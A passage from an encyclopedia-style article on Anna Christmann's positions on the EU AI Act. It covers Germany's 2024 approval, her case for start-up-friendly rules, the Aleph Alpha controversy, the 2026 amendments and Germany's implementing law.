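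On 30 January Wissing gave up his opposition, and the Economics and Justice Ministries announced that Germany would vote yes, as Table.Media reported. He called the outcome "an acceptable compromise", according to Agence Europe. Bloomberg (2024) quotes him as saying that he had campaigned "until the very end" for more innovation-friendly rules. He added that Germany would use all the room it had when implementing the Act to avoid double regulation.

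Wissing does not seem to have won any change to the Act itself, since Hacker had already described the text as probably final. He could point to the promise of a light-touch implementation, which the lead ministries also made. Pressure from within the government probably mattered more. Bertuzzi (2024) reports in *EU: Member states unanimously approve AI Act* that Wissing was isolated among the coalition partners and had to drop his reservations. Germany's decision also tipped the balance against France, which had held out as well.

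The ambassadors approved the Act unanimously on 2 February. In the Economics Ministry's press release (BMWK 2024), Habeck said the Act balanced the potential of AI against its risks. Buschmann called it a good day for innovation and fundamental rights, but wanted to keep reviewing whether the balance was right. Writing for the SPD in *„Ja“ zum europäischen AI Act*, Marvi and Zorn (2024) described Germany's approval as a commitment to regulation for trustworthy AI. The ministry's release does not quote Christmann, and searches found no public remark by her on the approval.

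## Her case for start-ups and an innovation-friendly law

On 15 November 2023, Barbara Benkstein of the AfD asked Christmann how the government could make the AI Act friendlier to business. According to the Bundestag transcript, Christmann replied that the government wanted good conditions for European companies to develop AI in Europe. She said the Act was meant to guard against certain fundamental risks, but above all to create a good environment for these companies. The Act does not rank its aims this way. Monsees and Fuß, in *The AI Act in Germany*, describe it as having two objectives, a working internal market and a high level of protection.

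Christmann's short answers in the two November sessions contain several concrete ideas for start-ups, each with a drawback, but not a full programme.

### What would make the law cheaper for a small firm

Regulation weighs more on small firms because much of the cost does not depend on sales. Sifted's *German startups rally behind new government's bid to water down AI Act* (2025) cites an estimate by the German AI Association and the investor General Catalyst that compliance could cost a start-up 200,000 euros a year and take more than twelve months. Both organisations have an interest in lighter rules. An annual cost of 200,000 euros is a tenth of revenue for a firm with sales of 2 million euros, but a thousandth for one with sales of 200 million. The larger firm would probably spend more in total, but still a much smaller share of its revenue.

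Christmann said Germany had argued for regulatory sandboxes throughout the negotiations. In a sandbox, a firm tests its system under an authority's supervision before selling it. A firm that makes CV-sorting software, for example, could find out whether its documentation was good enough instead of paying consultants for an estimate. The people whose applications the unfinished system processes bear the risk, and an authority that has advised a firm for months may be slower to penalise it later. Sandboxes also help only the firms that get a place. When Benkstein asked on 8 November how many AI test spaces the government was funding, Christmann did not have the number at hand.

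She preferred technical standards to the Act for some points, and such standards can save a small firm legal fees. If a firm follows an official European standard, the law presumes that it meets the requirements the standard covers, so its engineers can work from a specification and it needs fewer lawyers to interpret a broadly worded article. Monsees and Fuß call such standards indispensable, particularly for small firms without much legal expertise. But some questions, such as how far a CV sorter's results for men and women may differ, are political as well as technical, and job applicants have little say in a standards committee. In the session of 8 November, Parsa Marvi of the SPD supported the Left's call for wider public participation in standard-setting.

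Ronja Kemmer of the CDU/CSU asked at the same session who would supervise the Act in Germany. According to the Bundestag transcript, Christmann answered that the authorities already responsible for each sector should do it, and left open whether Germany would need new ones. She wanted to keep supervision separate from the approval of testing bodies to avoid bottlenecks. A maker of medical devices would continue to deal with officials who know its products. But those officials may know much less about machine learning, and two authorities may interpret the same article differently. Some products, such as the CV sorter, had no obvious sector authority.

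The absence of compulsory outside tests probably saves small makers of high-risk systems the most, since they pay no testing fee and do not have to wait for a testing body. Christmann defended this rule in committee only by calling it the Act's basic principle. The rule also gives up the most protection. If a firm's own tests miss a bias in its CV sorter, the firm will sell the biased product. Sandboxes and standards can provide the same protection for less money, but dropping outside tests removes a check.

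Benkstein also asked about EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager's remark that the Act would come too late, and whether Germany would seek a shorter transition period. Christmann did not address the transition period, but said the priority was to finish the Act because companies needed to know what the rules in Europe would be over the next few years. Uncertainty can cost a start-up money before any rule applies, since investors and customers cannot tell whether its product will count as high-risk.

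Two weeks later the German AI Association complained that the negotiators still had not agreed on terms for foundation models or their developers. It wanted a deal by the end of the year, but not a rushed text that left companies unsure of their duties.

### Aleph Alpha and the charge of protecting national champions

Christmann's wish for more room to develop models in Europe led to the sharpest question of the session on 15 November. Joana Cotar asked her about Yoshua Bengio's reported accusation that Germany and France were endangering the Act to protect national champions such as Aleph Alpha. Bengio was due to chair the expert panel that came out of the British AI safety summit, to which Germany had already nominated a member.

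Christmann answered that the government only wanted a quick conclusion and the best conditions for developers in Europe. Cotar then asked whether the government had discussed the matter with Bengio at the summit. Daniela Brönstrup, a head of department at the Economics Ministry, confirmed that she had spoken to him privately, but did not say what they discussed.

The reply denied the charge without mentioning Aleph Alpha. It did not settle the main question, because Aleph Alpha was one of the few companies developing such models in Europe. Any policy that helped European developers would help Aleph Alpha, whether or not the government had the company in mind.

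Aleph Alpha's published position only partly supports the charge. Both the company and the three governments opposed Spain's plan for tiers based on computing power, but Aleph Alpha had accepted binding duties for every foundation model, so the governments went further than it had publicly asked. The company may have asked for more in private. Their agreement on tiers does not prove influence, since the German AI Association also opposed them.

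The joint paper's proposal would also have been a poorly targeted way to protect Aleph Alpha from its American competitors, because it would have exempted OpenAI and Google from binding duties too, although the savings would have mattered more to a smaller company.

### Why an exemption might hurt small developers

The three governments even argued against exempting small European developers from the code, because customers might then trust them less.

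This argument makes sense from a customer's point of view, although it is an odd one for governments that wanted to spare European developers costs. A bank that uses a model to assess loan applications needs documentation for its own compliance. If a large American supplier has to provide it and a small European one does not, the bank has a reason to buy the American model. The European developer could follow the code voluntarily, but the bank could be less sure that it would continue. The same reasoning counts against a code without sanctions, because customers would have little reason to trust anyone who follows it.

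Reports differ on which EU institution had proposed the exemption. Parliament is an unlikely source, because its June 2023 text covered every developer, and the German AI Association described Parliament's position as "horizontal obligations for all" developers. The tiered plans from the Commission and Spain in October are closer to such an exemption, but they would still have kept transparency duties for all foundation models, and Spain's plan sorted models by computing power rather than company size.

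### Firms that build on other companies' models

Few start-ups train foundation models, and many more build products on models trained by others. Mozilla had this second group in mind when it called for duties on model developers, and the group's position is the main objection to Christmann's approach.

Suppose a firm with ten employees builds its CV sorter on a large company's model. To meet the high-risk requirements, the firm needs to know what data the model was trained on, which biases the developer found and how it tested for them. Without this information, the firm can test the model from outside, which costs money and reveals only the faults it thinks to look for. It can also switch to a better-documented model if there is one. Otherwise it has to accept liability for faults it may be unable to find, or give up the product.

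The German AI Association, which represents more than 400 mostly small companies, made a similar argument in its statement of 30 November 2023. It agreed with the three governments on much else, including that the Act should focus on high-risk applications and that existing law was sufficient for copyright. But it pointed out that firms using foundation models outnumber those developing them and are often small. Without adequate documentation, they would face expensive compliance work and "a liability risk that they cannot adequately manage".

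The association predicted that European model developers would lose customers if small firms avoided high-risk products. The remaining customers might prefer suppliers rich enough to protect them against legal claims, which would strengthen the largest companies. Light rules could therefore harm the European developers they were supposed to help. The statement contains no figures to support this prediction, but it is somewhat credible because the association also speaks for model developers and shared many of their objections to stricter rules.

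Christmann could have answered that she too wanted transparency rules for developers. Whether those rules would have been enough depends on how far a start-up could rely on them. Under the joint paper, a developer would at first have faced no sanctions if its model card left out what the CV sorter's maker needed. The association asked for a clearly defined list of minimum requirements and supported the spirit of the Commission's compromise proposal, which would have given model developers duties towards the firms that build on their models. The final Act contains such a duty, and on this point it serves most start-ups better than the joint paper would have.

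### Her advice against reopening the Act

In 2025, while still commissioner, Christmann gave a keynote at the DMEA, a trade fair for digital health. By then, some politicians and companies were calling for changes to the Act. According to DMEA's *Why Europe should stick to its AI Act*, she said questioning it again was "not my personal recommendation". She believed restarting the debate would create legal uncertainty for everyone over the next few years.

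This was more clearly her own opinion than anything she had said about the Act in committee, although it continued her earlier argument for a quick conclusion. She wanted Germany to apply the rules pragmatically and thought trustworthy AI could become a mark of quality for Europe. That idea resembles the three governments' concern about customers' trust, since in both cases rules help a company sell its product.

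Her main example of pragmatism was Germany's electronic patient record, which people receive unless they object. She said that after long debates about whether this was reasonable, only three to four percent had opted out. She also wanted private health companies to have access to research data. So she defended a stable AI Act while asking for fewer obstacles elsewhere.

Start-up founders disagreed about reopening the Act. In March 2025, during coalition talks, the CDU/CSU and SPD were discussing a revision to make it more "innovation-friendly", according to a leaked memo cited by Sifted. Daniel Khachab, founder of the restaurant-software company Choco, wanted to scrap the Act. Jonas Andrulis, founder of Aleph Alpha, welcomed less complexity but, like Christmann, worried that a revision might take a while and cause new uncertainty.

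### The EU amendments of 2026

The EU amended the Act anyway, through a law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, the National Law Review reports. The law confirmed the delay to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the CV sorter. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also provides more direct relief:

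- All small and medium-sized firms can use a simplified quality management system for high-risk AI, which was previously open only to microenterprises.
- Companies that have just outgrown the official definition of a medium-sized firm receive some of the same concessions.
- Firms must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it.
- Start-ups and other smaller companies get priority access to any sandbox that the Commission's AI Office sets up at EU level.

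These changes match much of what Christmann asked for in 2023, although she had advised against reopening the law to get them. In *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), ACT welcomes the changes on behalf of small technology firms, whose concerns about disproportionate duties it had raised with lawmakers.

Relaxing the obligations weakens or delays protection. Until December 2027, employers can use CV-sorting software that does not meet the high-risk requirements. Koever (2026) reports in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* that the consumer organisation BEUC objected to special treatment for machinery and feared that the Commission could later remove more products from the Act's scope without new legislation. The final text partly addresses this fear, because the Commission may limit requirements for a product only where other EU law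 protects people equally well.

Christmann's warning about uncertainty proved partly right. The negotiations broke down in late April 2026 and produced a provisional deal only in early May. The amendments took effect six days before the original August deadline, so a cautious start-up had to keep preparing for it in case they failed.

Keeping the original dates would also have caused problems. According to the regulation, the burden on companies was heavier than expected partly because technical standards were late and partly because some member states had not set up their supervision in time. Without a delay, the maker of the CV sorter would have faced the new duties before the standards meant to explain them were ready. This is a weakness in Christmann's preference for standards over detail in the law, because firms then depend on committees to finish on time.

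The changes were also narrower than the new debate she had warned about. They kept the Act's risk-based structure and added the ban on non-consensual sexual images.

### The German implementing law

Germany was one of the countries that missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming their supervisory authorities. According to Monsees and Fuß, the previous government published a draft law in December 2024, but the new government had to start again after the election. The law took effect on 29 July 2026, almost a year after the deadline. In committee, the governing CDU/CSU and SPD voted for it, the Greens and the AfD voted against, and the Left abstained, according to the Bundestag committee's report.

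The law gives the central role to the Federal Network Agency, or Bundesnetzagentur (2026). The agency supervises AI in areas that had no market regulator of their own, coordinates the other authorities and receives complaints. The financial regulator BaFin remains responsible for AI in financial services, and existing product authorities keep their sectors. This is close to Christmann's 2023 principle, with a central agency added for the gaps. She had left open the possibility of a new authority, but Germany did not create one.

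Supervision can still be complicated for a start-up. If it sells its CV sorter to a private employer, it deals with the Federal Network Agency. If a state ministry uses the same product, that state's authority is responsible. Bitkom's *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* welcomes the legal certainty the law brings, but warns of a patchwork if the sixteen states do not work together.

The law also contains the kind of help Christmann had called for. The Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) requires the Federal Network Agency to run at least one sandbox and provide guidance, particularly for small firms and start-ups. This guidance is general, and the law provides for advice on whether a particular system counts as high-risk only when a public body asks for it. A start-up can use the agency's online tool for a first estimate or apply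 for a place in the sandbox.

Firms can also test high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox if they submit a plan first. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the test counts as approved. The German AI Association's *Policy Prompt AI Act* (2026) pointed out this rule to members when the cabinet adopted the bill. The rule keeps small companies from waiting months for a reply, but if the authority is overworked, a firm may begin testing on real people before any official has examined the plan.
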